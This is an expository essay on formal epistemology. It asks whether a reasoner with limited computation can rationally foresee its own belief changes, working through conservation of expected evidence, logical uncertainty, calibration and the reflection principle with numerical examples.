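# Whether a bounded reasoner should be able to predict its own belief changes from further computation

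## The question and the ideas it rests on

Suppose a person gives a mathematical claim a 60% chance of being true, but expects to give it 80% after an hour of thinking, without consulting any books or running any experiments. Is anything wrong with the 60%?

If she expected an observation to raise her confidence, she would have to revise either the 60% or the forecast, because under probability theory a coherent person cannot expect an observation to raise her confidence on average. The case is harder when she expects the change to come from further thinking. The standard theory describes reasoners who have already drawn every conclusion open to them, so it gives little guidance to someone who is still working. Philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists have looked for a replacement since at least 1950, and they still disagree about her case.

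A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, so this person has a credence of 0.6. A conditional credence, written P(H|E), is the credence she gives to H on the supposition that E is true. The usual definition is P(H and E)/P(E), which makes sense only if P(E) is above zero. A bounded reasoner, which includes every human and every computer, has limited time and computing power and so cannot see at once everything that follows from what it knows.

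"Expects" here refers to the average of the credences she might hold at the end of the hour, each weighted by how likely she thinks it is. If she is at 0.6 and sees an even chance of ending at 0.9 or 0.3, she expects 0.6, which matches her current credence and is unobjectionable. If she instead sees an even chance of ending at 0.95 or 0.65, she expects 0.8, even though her current credence is 0.6.

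Mathematicians call a sequence without this kind of drift a martingale. Its expected next value, given what is known so far, equals its present value. A gambler's fortune in a fair game is the textbook example. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), a paper on the beliefs of language models, states the condition for any number of steps ahead, which is equivalent because a sequence with no expected change at any single step has none over many. The question about the 60%, then, is whether a bounded reasoner's credences should form a martingale when only computation is changing them.

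### Conservation of expected evidence

Let H be a claim, and let E be something whose truth the person is about to learn. The theorem of conservation of expected evidence is

P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not E)P(not E)

and its proof takes two lines:

1. Exactly one of E and not-E is true, so P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E).
2. By the definition of conditional credence, P(H and E) = P(H|E)P(E), and P(H and not E) = P(H|not E)P(not E).

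The right-hand side of the theorem is the average of the two credences she may come to hold, weighted by how likely she thinks each is.

A householder has credence 0.3 that his heating system has a leak, and he will read the pressure gauge in the morning. He thinks the gauge will show a drop with probability 0.9 if there is a leak and, because the gauge is old, 0.2 if there isn't. His credence in a drop is therefore 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. A drop would raise his credence in a leak to 0.27/0.41, or about 0.66. A steady reading would lower it to 0.03/0.59, or about 0.05. The average of these two credences, weighted by the probability of each reading, is 0.41 × 0.66 + 0.59 × 0.05, which is 0.30, the same as his current credence.

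The name comes from Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, which opens with the witch trials as the priest Friedrich Spee described them in 1631. Accusers took a woman's fear as proof of her guilt, but they also took her calm as proof, since witches were said to put on a bold front. Both outcomes raise the credence in her guilt, so their average exceeds the starting credence, which the identity rules out. The identity is much older than the essay. LessWrong's reference page of the same title lists two of its other names, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations.

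The theorem relates credences that a person holds at one moment. People often treat it as a claim about how her beliefs will change, but that claim also requires assuming that she will learn whether E is true and nothing more, and that she will then adopt the matching conditional credence. Someone who expects to be drunk, or to forget, can foresee a change of belief without any fault in her present credences. Such cases are counterexamples to the reflection principle, Bas van Fraassen's rule tying present credence directly to future credence.

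The theorem also allows a person to predict which way her credence will probably move. Demski (2019), in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gives the example of a person who already mostly believes a universal law. On any given day she will probably meet no counterexample and grow slightly more confident, but there is a small chance that she will meet one and drop the law altogether. She can predict with some confidence that her credence will rise. The theorem only requires the average change to be zero, and the rare large fall cancels the likely small rise. *Martingale Score* (2025), another paper on language models, therefore slightly overstates the martingale property when it says that the direction of an update should not be predictable from the prior (the credence held before learning).

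### A calculation in place of the observation

Suppose a machine draws a random whole number near 10¹² and keeps it hidden. By the prime number theorem, about one in ln N numbers near N is prime. The natural logarithm of 10¹² is about 27.6, so an observer should assign a probability of 1/27.6, or about 0.036, that the hidden number is prime. The machine then performs trial division by each of the 25 primes below 100 and reports whether any of them divides the number exactly.

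About 88% of numbers this size have a prime factor below 100. If the machine reports one, her credence falls to 0. The other 12% include all the primes in the range, so if the machine reports no such factor, her credence rises to 0.036/0.12, or about 0.30. Her average credence over the two reports is 0.88 × 0 + 0.12 × 0.30 = 0.036.

The machine can go on dividing, and the balance holds at each stage:

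| Primes tried so far | Share of numbers with no factor found | Credence that such a number is prime |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.036 |
| Up to 100 | 12.0% | 0.30 |
| Up to 1,000 | 8.1% | 0.45 |
| Up to about a million | 3.6% | 1 |

In every row, the second column times the third is 0.036. The last row reaches certainty because a composite number near 10¹² must have a prime factor no larger than its square root, which is about a million. The expected probability after moving to the next row also equals the current one. Someone whose probability has reached 0.30 sees about a 67% chance of it rising to 0.45 and a 33% chance of it falling to 0, which averages 0.30.

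At the start, she can be 88% sure that her credence will fall and still expect no change on average. She can also expect to end up closer to the truth. If we score a prime as 1 and a composite as 0, the expected squared distance between her credence and that score is about 0.035 before the first round of division and about 0.025 after it. Much of the later theory depends on distinguishing the expected change in her credence from the expected improvement in its accuracy.

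So far, the example uses only ordinary probability. The machine's report comes from a calculation, but it serves as an observation because it carries information about which number came up. A reasoner that had unlimited computing power but had not seen the number would also start at 0.036, and its probability would change by the same amounts after the same reports.

### One fixed number

She might instead see a specific number, 1,000,000,000,039, printed on a sheet of paper, with nothing drawn at random. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, suggests 1/ln N as a reasonable guess at the chance that a large, complicated N is prime when one has not yet tested it for divisors. This again gives 0.036, but the estimate changes after a few easy checks. The last digit shows that neither 2 nor 5 divides the number, and the digits add up to 13, so 3 does not divide it either.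 Allowing for those facts raises the estimate to about 0.14.

In fact the number is prime, and this follows from rules of arithmetic that she has known since school. She is unsure only because she has not done the divisions, not because she lacks information about the world. Logical uncertainty is this kind of uncertainty, about a claim that logic or mathematics already settles but that the reasoner has not worked out.

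Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, distinguish logical uncertainty from ordinary uncertainty with the example of a computer whose program the reasoner knows. The reasoner might be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss they did not see, or because the program computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even and they have not had time to work it out. Further thinking can resolve only the second kind of uncertainty, and the reasoner's beliefs should change as it does.

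Mathematicians face this second sort of uncertainty all the time. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and his co-authors felt tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, and wondered by how much. The survey *Math for AI safety* (2026) raises the same problem outside mathematics, for a program that has to estimate how another program will behave before it can prove anything about it.

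Strictly, the laws of probability do not allow a reasoner to be uncertain about a mathematical truth. One of them requires that if A implies B, then P(A) is no greater than P(B). A mathematical truth follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. So, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out for a digit of pi, a perfectly coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. The same applies to whether the number on the sheet is prime. The idealisation that a reasoner is certain of every logical consequence of what it knows is called logical omniscience. The statistician I. J. Good recognised the difficulty in 1950, and L. J. Savage argued the point in 1967 using the digits of pi.

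Conservation of expected evidence holds only trivially for a logically omniscient reasoner looking at 1,000,000,000,039, because that reasoner has no uncertainty to update. Let H be "the number is prime" and E be "no prime below 100 divides it". Both have credence 1. Not-E has credence 0, so defining P(H|not E) as a ratio would mean dividing by zero, and without that term the theorem reduces to 1 = 1. The person whose credence in H is 0.036 or 0.14 does have uncertainty to update, but the proof doesn't cover her because it assumes laws of probability that her credences already violate.

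People nevertheless reason about mathematics with these laws, often sensibly. In a comment on Yuan's essay, the philosopher of mathematics David Corfield describes someone who has derived a formula for the curved surface area of a truncated cone and is 50% sure of it. A friend then tells him that the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring when the height is set to zero. Corfield gives a probability of 0.1 to the formula being wrong but still passing this check. The probability of a pass is therefore 0.6, and a pass raises the person's credence in the formula from 0.5 to 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. A failure, with probability 0.4, would have lowered it to 0. Weighted by their probabilities, these two outcomes average to his original credence of 0.5, as they should, even though algebra had already settled the result of the check.

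Corfield's numbers balance because he treats the unfinished algebra as the householder treats the gauge, but it isn't obvious that he has to. Someone could assign the formula a probability of 0.5, be fairly sure that it will pass this test and others, and still keep that probability at 0.5 until the tests are done.

### Two answers

One answer is that a reasoner makes a mistake if she can foresee which way her credence will drift, whether the drift comes from new observations or from further thought. *Your future self's credences should be unpredictable to you*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that if a person can tell what credence her reasoning will lead her to, she should adopt it now, because she can already use whatever consideration will persuade her later. The essay compares her to a deep stock market, where a trader who foresees what everybody will believe tomorrow buys or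 sells today, and the trade moves today's price to reflect that belief.

Readers of the essay raised an obvious objection, the case of a brainwashing machine that will convince its victim that the moon is made of green cheese. The essay's rule doesn't apply to that case because it covers only credences reached by one's own reasoning. On this view, the person whose credence is 60% should say 80%. If she is right about the effect of the hour's thought, she could skip it, at least as far as her average credence goes.

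The other answer starts from the computation that the correction would require. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), credences worked out with limited resources cannot be expected to obey the laws of probability, because obeying them itself takes computation. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an obstacle that more time or computing power would not remove. It follows from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem that no computable assignment of probabilities can be consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory.

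They also point out that the usual penalty for incoherence, the Dutch book, has much less force here. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the bettor when offered, that together guarantee a loss. The penalty is weaker because anyone who has worked out a consequence that the bettor missed can construct one. On this view, a reasoner that cannot foresee its conclusions will therefore drift, and blaming it for that amounts to blaming it for not being omniscient.

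Demski and Garrabrant also describe the trust such a reasoner needs in its later self. For example, a driver plans her route to a new city without planning each step, and trusts herself to manage the rest when she gets there. A logically omniscient agent can't trust its later self to act rationally without also predicting what it will do, because knowing that it will act rationally is enough to work out its actions.

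The second answer is right that a bounded reasoner's credences, taken over the whole of arithmetic, will contain drift that the reasoner cannot remove. But this does not by itself excuse the person who said 60%, because she has already forecast the 80% and could adopt it with almost no effort. The first answer, in turn, becomes unreasonable if it condemns her for drift that only a much faster reasoner could have spotted. To judge either answer, we need to know what she could foresee with the time and computing power she had when she said 60%.

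## What it means for a change of belief to be predictable

Before her hour of thought, the person who said 60% might be able to predict where her credence will end up on average, which way it will probably move, how far it will move, or when. Conservation of expected evidence restricts only the average, but it is easy to misapply it to the others.

### A search for a proof

A mathematician has credence 0.5 that a conjecture has a proof short enough for her computer to find. The full search takes ten hours, and she thinks such a proof, if there is one, is equally likely to turn up at any moment during the search.

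Suppose she looks at the screen after five hours. The chance that a proof exists is 0.5, and if one does, the computer has an even chance of having found it by then. So she has a 0.25 chance of seeing a proof, which would raise her credence to 1, and a 0.75 chance of seeing a blank screen. In a third of the blank-screen cases, a proof exists but lies in the second half of the search, so a blank screen would lower her credence to 1/3. Her expected credence is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5, the same as her credence now, so there is no drift even though her credence will probably fall.

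After t hours without a proof, her credence should be (10 − t)/(20 − t), which gives these figures:

| Hours searched | Chance that the proof has turned up | Credence if it has not | Chance, if it has not, that it turns up in the next hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.056 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.067 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.083 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0 | n/a |

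Her average credence is 0.5 in every row. But if no proof exists, her hourly log will show ten falls in a row, ending at 0. She would still have been wrong to start at 0, because she estimates that half of such searches succeed. Someone reading the log may nevertheless think she was too slow to admit the obvious.

*Martingale Score* and *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which tests the beliefs of language models over a series of experiments, both describe the martingale property as a ban on predicting the direction of an update. The formal condition in the second paper, however, concerns the average update. Demski's *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the case where the wording is exactly right, which is when the starting credence is 50% and the evidence is equally likely to point either way. The mathematician starts at 50%,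 but the evidence in that example is not equally likely to point either way.

As a search continues without success, the chance of ever finding something can fall while the chance of finding it at the next step rises. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) considers a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, each equally likely to hold it. After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has dropped from 0.80 to 0.67, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 0.10 to 0.17. The last two columns of the table show the same pattern for the proof. The longer the mathematician searches without success, the less she should believe in the proof, but the more she should expect to see it in the next hour.

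She may also know the size of a change without knowing its direction. Take someone with credence 0.5 that the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, who is about to finish calculating it. Her credence will go to 0 or 1, so it will move by exactly 0.5, and she may even know to the minute when this will happen. In general, a person with credence p who is about to become certain will move up by 1 − p with probability p, and down by p with probability 1 − p. Then

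- the average change is p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0;
- the average squared change is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The second quantity is 0.25 for someone with a credence of 0.5 and 0.09 for someone with a credence of 0.9. A coherent person who knows that an answer is coming should therefore expect her credence to move, and her present credence determines how far she should expect it to move on this measure.

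Like the observer of the trial divisions, the mathematician can expect to end up closer to the truth. If a proof exists, her credence that it does is equally likely to be 1 or 1/3 after five hours, which averages to 2/3. If no proof exists, her credence that one does will be 1/3, so her credence that none exists will be 2/3. Either way, her average credence in the right answer rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Fernandez (2019), in *The Principle of Predicted Improvement*, presents the general result that the credence a person expects to have in the true hypothesis after learning is never lower than the credence she expects to have in it now. This is compatible with conservation of expected evidence because she doesn't yet know which hypothesis is true.

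None of these forecasts involves drift, but *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, an essay on LessWrong, discusses one that does. A man has credence 0.5 that abortion is wrong and 0.5 that guns increase safety. He treats the two claims as independent, so his credence that they are both true or both false is also 0.5. He knows that he is about to form political opinions, and that almost everyone who does so ends up accepting both claims or rejecting both. Suppose he thinks he is equally likely to end at 0.9 on each or at 0.1 on each, and expects still to treat them as independent. His expected future credence in each claim remains 0.5. But his credence that they are both true or both false will rise to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 in either case, and he can predict this now. Dorst argues that a rational person can be in this position.

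### Who makes the prediction

A person might have credence 0.14 that 1,000,000,000,039 is prime. Someone whose computer has already done the divisions can predict that her credence will rise to 1 if she tries dividing by all 78,498 primes below a million. If that prediction counted against her 0.14, the only acceptable credences about arithmetic would be 0 and 1, because every later stage of a deterministic computation follows from the first. Her rationality therefore doesn't depend on what an outsider with a faster computer can foresee.

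A forecast of her own does count, as it did for the person who said 60%, because it conflicts with another opinion she already holds.

She could predict other changes but has not done so. Someone who glances at the length of the number and says 0.036 could get to 0.14 in a few seconds with the easy checks on its digits. She has made no forecast that her estimate could contradict, but she could have made one with very little work. Whether this counts against her depends on how much work we can fairly expect of her.

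Cryptographers define exactly what it means for a bit to be unpredictable to an observer with limited computation. A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic procedure that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), on game theory for players whose utility depends on the computation they use, limits both the size and the running time of an observer's program. The generator's output is unpredictable within those limits if no such observer, after seeing any initial stretch of it, can guess the next bit with a probability significantly better than 1/2. An observer with more time might guess every bit correctly.

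*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much difference this makes. Suppose a cryptographically secure generator stretches a seed of k random bits into n bits. An observer with unlimited computing power has only k bits of uncertainty about the output, because the seed determines all of it. The paper proves that the uncertainty is nearly n bits for an observer limited to polynomial time, meaning a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. If the theorem is a fair guide to practical sizes, a million-bit output from a 256-bit seed would carry 256 bits of uncertainty for the unlimited observer and about a million for the limited one. The proof assumes that such generators exist, which cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

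Suppose a reasoner has the generator's program and its first 999,999 bits of output, but not the seed. In principle, she could try every possible seed until one reproduced those bits, then read off the millionth. In practice she can't, so her best credence that the millionth bit is a 1 is 0.5. Someone who has the seed knows which way her credence will move when she learns the answer, but she couldn't have predicted this with any procedure she was able to run.

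The digits of pi are the standard example in this literature, but according to *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), it appears to be unknown whether anyone can guess the nth digit better than chance in less time than a fixed multiple of n. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a good reasoner should give about 10% to "the nth digit of pi is a 7" for large n, provided it has no efficient way to guess the digit. If somebody found a shortcut, a quick calculation could improve on that 10%. The 10% expresses the reasoner's uncertainty and does not mean that the digit is random. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* criticises earlier models of bounded reasoners for tending to confuse the two.

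### One question or many

If further work will settle a claim, then of two programs, one that only prints "up" and one that only prints "down", one correctly predicts which way the reasoner's credence will go. Both run instantly, so whether a change of belief about a single claim was predictable can't depend on whether some fast program could have predicted it. The correct prediction counts against the reasoner only if she has some reason to trust the program that makes it. That reason might be her own opinion about the claim or the program's success on many other claims, and the two lead to different averages.

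Suppose the mathematician runs her ten-hour search on 1,000 conjectures and gives each a 0.5 chance of having a proof. By her own probabilities, each search is free of drift. But only 300 of the conjectures have proofs. After five hours, the computer will have found about 150 proofs. Her credence is then 1 for those 150 conjectures and 1/3 for the other 850, so her average credence has fallen from 0.5 to (150 + 283)/1,000, or about 0.43.

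| | At the start | After five hours | After ten hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average credence she expects | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average credence she has | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

She updated correctly, but her starting credences were miscalibrated, because the claims she put at 50% turned out true 30% of the time. Had she started at 0.3, a blank screen after five hours would have taken her to 0.15/0.85, or 0.18, and her average credence over all 1,000 would have stayed at 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.18, or 0.3.

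Conversely, a person's credences can drift according to her own probabilities but not according to the frequencies. She may believe that an hour's thought tends to raise her credences by 0.1, when a record of several hundred such hours would show no average change.

A record of past results can bring the two averages into agreement. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) describes a gambler who finds that only 15% of the events he rated at 20% have happened. He can then say 15% whenever his usual method gives 20%. The mathematician could make the same kind of correction after her first thousand searches. Until she knows her record, the fault is only in the frequencies. But if she knows it and thinks the next thousand conjectures are similar, yet still gives each of them 0.5, her opinions conflict with each other, because she expects those credences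 to fall to an average of 0.3.

Credences that are calibrated both before and after further thought do not drift, but a lack of drift does not guarantee calibration. Suppose half of the claims that a person puts at 0.5 are true. If her later credences in those claims are also calibrated, their average must equal the share that is true, which is 0.5, so there is no drift. Someone who puts every claim at 0.5 and never thinks again also has no drift, even if only 30% of the claims are true. But if a person's thinking always ends in the right answer, her final credences are all 0 or 1 and their average is the share that is true, so any miscalibration at the start must appear as drift.

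This connection is useful because revisions can be observed before the answers are known. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) derives a test that uses only the revisions to check whether successive forecasts of one quantity are calibrated. Regression tests on people and language models likewise check for drift in the frequencies.

Calibration can be defined using either kind of average. People usually check it against data. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) starts from the statistician A. P. Dawid's 1982 remark that anyone who updates their beliefs should want to be calibrated, but it defines calibration relative to the set of probability distributions that represents the agent's own uncertainty. A reasoner could satisfy that definition perfectly and still be poorly calibrated against data, as the mathematician was.

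Frequencies also depend on how we group the claims. Suppose a reasoner assigns a credence of 0.5 to each of 1,000 claims and 500 turn out to be true. Once she has settled them all, her average credence will still be 0.5. But suppose that 350 of the 500 claims in number theory are true, and 150 of the 500 in geometry. Her average credence will then rise to 0.7 in number theory and fall to 0.3 in geometry. With a record of similar claims, she could have predicted both changes, because she can easily sort claims by subject before working on them. Sorting them into true and false would show larger changes, from 0.5 to 1 and from 0.5 to 0, but those do not count against her because she cannot sort the claims that way until she has finished the work.

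### The norm in dispute

Let P(H) be a reasoner's credence in a mathematical claim H. The reasoner will do a stated amount of further computing, make no new observations, and then hold a credence P′(H). Let B be the time and computing power it can spend before it has to state P(H). The norm against predictable drift has two parts:

1. **For a single claim.** If the reasoner can work out within B the average of the values that P′(H) might take, weighted by its own present credences, then P(H) should equal that average.
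2. **For many claims.** Over a long series of claims, no procedure that the reasoner could run within B should pick out in advance a large group of claims for which P′(H) − P(H) averages noticeably above or below zero.

The person who said 60% and expected 80% violates the first part. The second part resembles the requirement in the theory of logical induction that no efficient trader can exploit a reasoner's beliefs.

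## The reflection principle and its exceptions

The norm for a single claim has a close relative that philosophers have argued over since 1984, when Bas van Fraassen proposed it in a paper called "Belief and the Will". If P is a person's credence today and P′ is her credence at some later time, van Fraassen's reflection principle requires that

P(H | P′(H) = r) = r

for every claim H and every number r. In other words, she should treat her later self as an expert. On the supposition that she will be 70% sure of H tomorrow, her credence in H should be 0.7.

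Her present credence must therefore equal her expected later credence. Let r₁, r₂ and so on be the credences she thinks she might end up with.

1. Exactly one of them will be her later credence, so P(H) is the sum of P(H | P′(H) = rᵢ) × P(P′(H) = rᵢ) over all of them.
2. By reflection, each P(H | P′(H) = rᵢ) is just rᵢ, so P(H) is the sum of rᵢ × P(P′(H) = rᵢ), which is the average she expects.

So the person who sees an even chance of ending at 0.95 or 0.65 should already be at 0.80.

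The converse fails, because a person can expect no drift and still violate reflection. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) retells Patrick Maher's example of a magician, Persi, who will report how a fair coin landed. His listener is 90% sure that he knows, and thinks that otherwise he will guess. But Persi is so eloquent that she will end up certain of whatever he reports. Her credence in heads is 0.5 now and will become 1 or 0 with equal probability, so she expects no change on average. Yet if she supposes that she will become certain of heads, her credence in heads should be only 0.95, rather than the 1 that reflection requires, because there is a 5% chance that Persi will have guessed wrong. The principle therefore rules out foreseen overconfidence as well as foreseen drift, so an objection to it may not apply to the norm against drift.

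### The bets against a foreseen change

Van Fraassen argued for the reflection principle with a Dutch book. Suppose someone has credence 0.50 in H and is sure that she will have credence 0.70 tomorrow. Today a bookmaker offers her 50 cents for a ticket that pays its holder one dollar if H is true. She thinks the price is fair and sells. Tomorrow she will think 70 cents is a fair price for the same ticket, so she will buy it back. She will then have lost 20 cents, whether H is true or false.

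If she only thinks that she might reach 0.70, the bookmaker needs one more bet. Say she gives it a 40% chance, and her credence in H, supposing it happens, is still 0.50. She again sells the ticket for 50 cents, but the sale is void unless her credence reaches 0.70. She also bets on her own credence, winning 12 cents if it reaches 0.70 and losing 8 cents if it does not, which is fair at 40%. If her credence falls short, she loses 8 cents. If it reaches 0.70, she loses 20 cents on the ticket and wins 12 on the side bet, for the same net loss of 8 cents. Bets of the same form would cost Persi's listener 2.5 cents.

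The bookmaker in this story uses only the reasoner's opinions, including her opinion about tomorrow, and then observes how her credence changes. He doesn't need to know anything about H, so she can't blame her loss on his being better at mathematics. Demski and Garrabrant's complaint about Dutch books therefore doesn't apply here.

Isaac Levi and Maher objected that a bettor who sees the second transaction coming will refuse the first, though Briggs finds Brian Skyrms's reply compelling. Even if she did refuse, she would only protect her money. She would still think the right price is 50 cents while expecting to think tomorrow that it is 70 cents.

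Philosophers use the same three bets to defend conditionalization, the rule that someone who learns E and nothing more should adopt her old conditional credence P(H|E) as her new credence in H. The only change is that "she learns E" replaces "her credence reaches 0.70". This shared argument became a problem when critics began to find counterexamples to reflection. Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, describes two responses. Some philosophers concluded that every Dutch book argument whose bets are spread over time must be flawed, including the one for conditionalization. Others looked for a principled difference between the argument for reflection and the argument for conditionalization.

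### What the principle takes for granted

Briggs shows that reflection follows from the laws of probability for a person who meets these conditions:

- She knows her own present credences, including the conditional ones.
- She will learn exactly one of a list of mutually exclusive pieces of evidence.
- She is certain that whatever she learns will be true.
- She is certain that she will update by her present conditional credences, and is right to regard that as the proper way to update.

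Jonathan Weisberg had proved a very similar result in 2007, assuming that the agent is certain she will still know her own credences after learning.

The example of the householder with the suspected leak illustrates the proof. He knows that his credence in a leak will be 0.66 if the gauge shows a drop and 0.05 if it doesn't. Supposing that his credence will be 0.66 therefore amounts to supposing that the gauge will show a drop, and his current credence in a leak given a drop is 0.66. If several readings would all lead him to the same credence r, his current credence in a leak given that one of them occurs is an average of numbers that all equal r, so it is also r.

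The reflection principle applies to a reasoner only if she is certain that she will update perfectly. It does not apply to someone who will in fact update perfectly but doubts that she will. Van Fraassen argued that conditionalization by itself implies reflection, but according to Briggs, Weisberg showed that the argument confuses the opinions a person might actually reach with those she thinks she might reach.

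Most of the counterexamples involve people who have such doubts. David Christensen's 1991 example is a drug called LSQ, which makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. By reflection, a person who is certain that she will take LSQ tonight should already have a credence of 0.99 that she can fly. But she expects to abandon her present way of updating. A bookmaker could pay her a tenth of a cent today for a ticket on her flying and sell it back to her for 99 cents tomorrow. She would lose about five times as much as the person who drifts from 0.50 to 0.70, yet nothing is wrong with her credence today.

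William Talbott's example, also from 1991, involves only ordinary forgetting. A diner who is eating spaghetti knows that she will later remember having had dinner but not what it was, and that she eats spaghetti at 10% of her dinners. Her credence that she had spaghetti tonight will therefore fall from near certainty to 0.10. Reflection would require her to lower it to 0.10 now, while she is still eating the spaghetti.

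In Frank Arntzenius's example (2003), monks toss a fair coin to decide whether a traveller goes to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by sea, they will replace her memories of the sea with false memories of the mountains. She is now on the mountain path and can see it, so she is certain of her route. She will keep her accurate memories of the mountains, but on arrival she won't be able to rule out that the monks implanted them, so her credence that she came by the mountains will be 1/2. She will lose her certainty even though nobody has tampered with her mind, because the monks would have given her memories of the mountains if she had gone by sea.

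Van Fraassen (1995) replied that most of his critics' examples resembled the case of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his judgement when he heard the sirens. He also offered a more general principle and argued for it without Dutch books. Others restricted the original principle. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) uses "guru" for an adviser whose judgement one trusts completely, and says one should believe roughly what one expects the guru would believe if she also had one's extra evidence. The diner's later self would be sure that she had eaten spaghetti if she were told what was on the plate, so the diner can trust her later judgement without adopting her later credence. Spohn (2023) likewise accepts the later self as an expert if it is better informed and unaffected by forgetfulness, tiredness, drugs or prejudice.

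Briggs gives a formula for how far to discount a later credence:

P(H | P′(H) = r) = r − D

Here D is the average amount by which r would exceed the credence that the person now thinks the circumstances leading to r would justify. For Persi's listener, D is 0.05, so the formula gives 0.95. If the drug taker thinks that no evidence could justify 0.99, and that her later conviction will have no bearing on whether she can fly, then D is 0.99 minus her present credence, and by the formula she should leave her credence where it is. As Briggs acknowledges, the formula follows from the probability calculus, so it holds for every coherent person. It is useful for the same reason as Bayes's theorem, since D is often easier to work out than the conditional credence.

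### Incoherence and self-doubt

A bookmaker can take 99 cents from the drug taker even if nothing is wrong with her credence. Christensen argues that bets made at different times show only that a person's earlier and later opinions disagree, which is no more irrational than two people disagreeing. Briggs thinks this goes too far, because nobody could plan or draw inferences if her earlier and later selves were no more consistent with each other than two strangers are.

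In the doctoral thesis *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, which contains the same argument, Briggs (2009) instead distinguishes two faults that a Dutch book can expose. The distinction is easiest to see with simultaneous bets. Let A and B be incompatible claims. Someone who gives each of them 0.3 but gives "A or B" 0.7 will buy a $1 ticket on "A or B" for 70 cents and sell $1 tickets on A and on B for 30 cents each. The payouts cancel, so her incoherent credences lose her 10 cents however things turn out.

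Someone whose credences are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, as they should be, might still think there is a 20% chance that hers are really the faulty ones. She will pay 2 cents for a ticket that returns 10 cents if they are. The bookmaker adds the three earlier bets, on the condition that her credences are faulty. If they aren't, she loses 2 cents. If they are, she gains 8 cents on the ticket but loses 10 cents on the three bets, because she would trade at the faulty prices. She loses 2 cents either way, but only because the prices she would accept change along with her credences. At the prices she actually accepts, the three conditional bets cancel out, so she would be 8 cents ahead if her suspicion were correct.

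Briggs calls the drug taker's fault self-doubt, which means suspecting oneself of incoherence. To distinguish self-doubt from incoherence, Briggs holds the bets fixed and asks whether they lose in every possible case or only in those where the person's beliefs would lead her to accept them. By this test, updating against one's conditional credences is incoherent, whereas violating reflection is self-doubt. The drug taker suspects, correctly, that she will not update as she now thinks she should. Briggs sees nothing wrong with self-doubt in someone who has reason to think that incoherence is unavoidable or worth accepting, such as a person who will be forced to take LSQ, or one who thinks Persi is worth listening to even though he will make her overconfident.

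A bounded reasoner that understands its situation will always have some self-doubt, because it knows that its credences break the laws of probability somewhere in mathematics. This self-doubt does not excuse every drift. Briggs's examples excuse a person for keeping her present credence when she distrusts the later one, but the person who said 60% trusts the later credence more.

### When it is unclear what the evidence supports

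Briggs's proof also assumes that a person knows what credence her evidence supports. Dorst (2016), in *Evidence*, argues that she often doesn't and that she may still be rational. In his example, three engineers study the same file to decide whether a plane is safe. Lois's credence that it is safe is 0.5 and Hiedi's is 0.9. Mil's is 0.7, but she is unsure whether the evidence supports her figure or one of the others. She is inclined to agree with Lois about how the controls handle, but she has raised her credence because Hiedi is more of an expert.

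Suppose Mil now learns that 0.7 was exactly what the evidence supported. She can infer that Hiedi was wrong, so she no longer has a reason to lean toward Hiedi's view, and her credence should drop to 0.6. Reflection, applied to the credence the evidence supports, would keep her at 0.7.

Dorst uses a theorem that Dov Samet proved in 1997 to show that the conflict is general. In any model with finitely many possibilities, reflection requires a person to be certain that she is never unsure what her evidence supports. A simplified version of Mil's case shows why. Let M be the claim that the middling opinion is the right one, and suppose that this opinion gives M a credence of 0.4, while the other two give M different credences. If the right credence in M is 0.4, then the middling opinion is right, and so M is true. M is therefore certain on the supposition that its right credence is 0.4, but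 reflection requires a credence of 0.4 on that same supposition.

Elga proposed a repair in 2013. Let π be a complete set of credences. According to his New Reflection principle,

P(H | π is the right set of credences) = π(H | π is the right set of credences)

so that a person who learns which credences are right must also let those credences take account of this news. Applied to Mil, it gives 0.6.

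Dorst agrees that New Reflection is true but considers it too weak, because it permits the following case. A clock has no markings, and its hand is equally likely to point to any of twelve positions. Someone will glance at it and will be able to narrow the position down only to the true one and its two neighbours. If the hand points to 2, she should give 1/3 each to 1, 2 and 3, so her credence that the position is odd will be 2/3, although 2 is even. If the hand points to 3, she should give 1/3 each to 2, 3 and 4, so her credence that the position is odd will be only 1/3. She can therefore tell before she looks that her evidence will mislead her about whether the position is odd, wherever the hand points.

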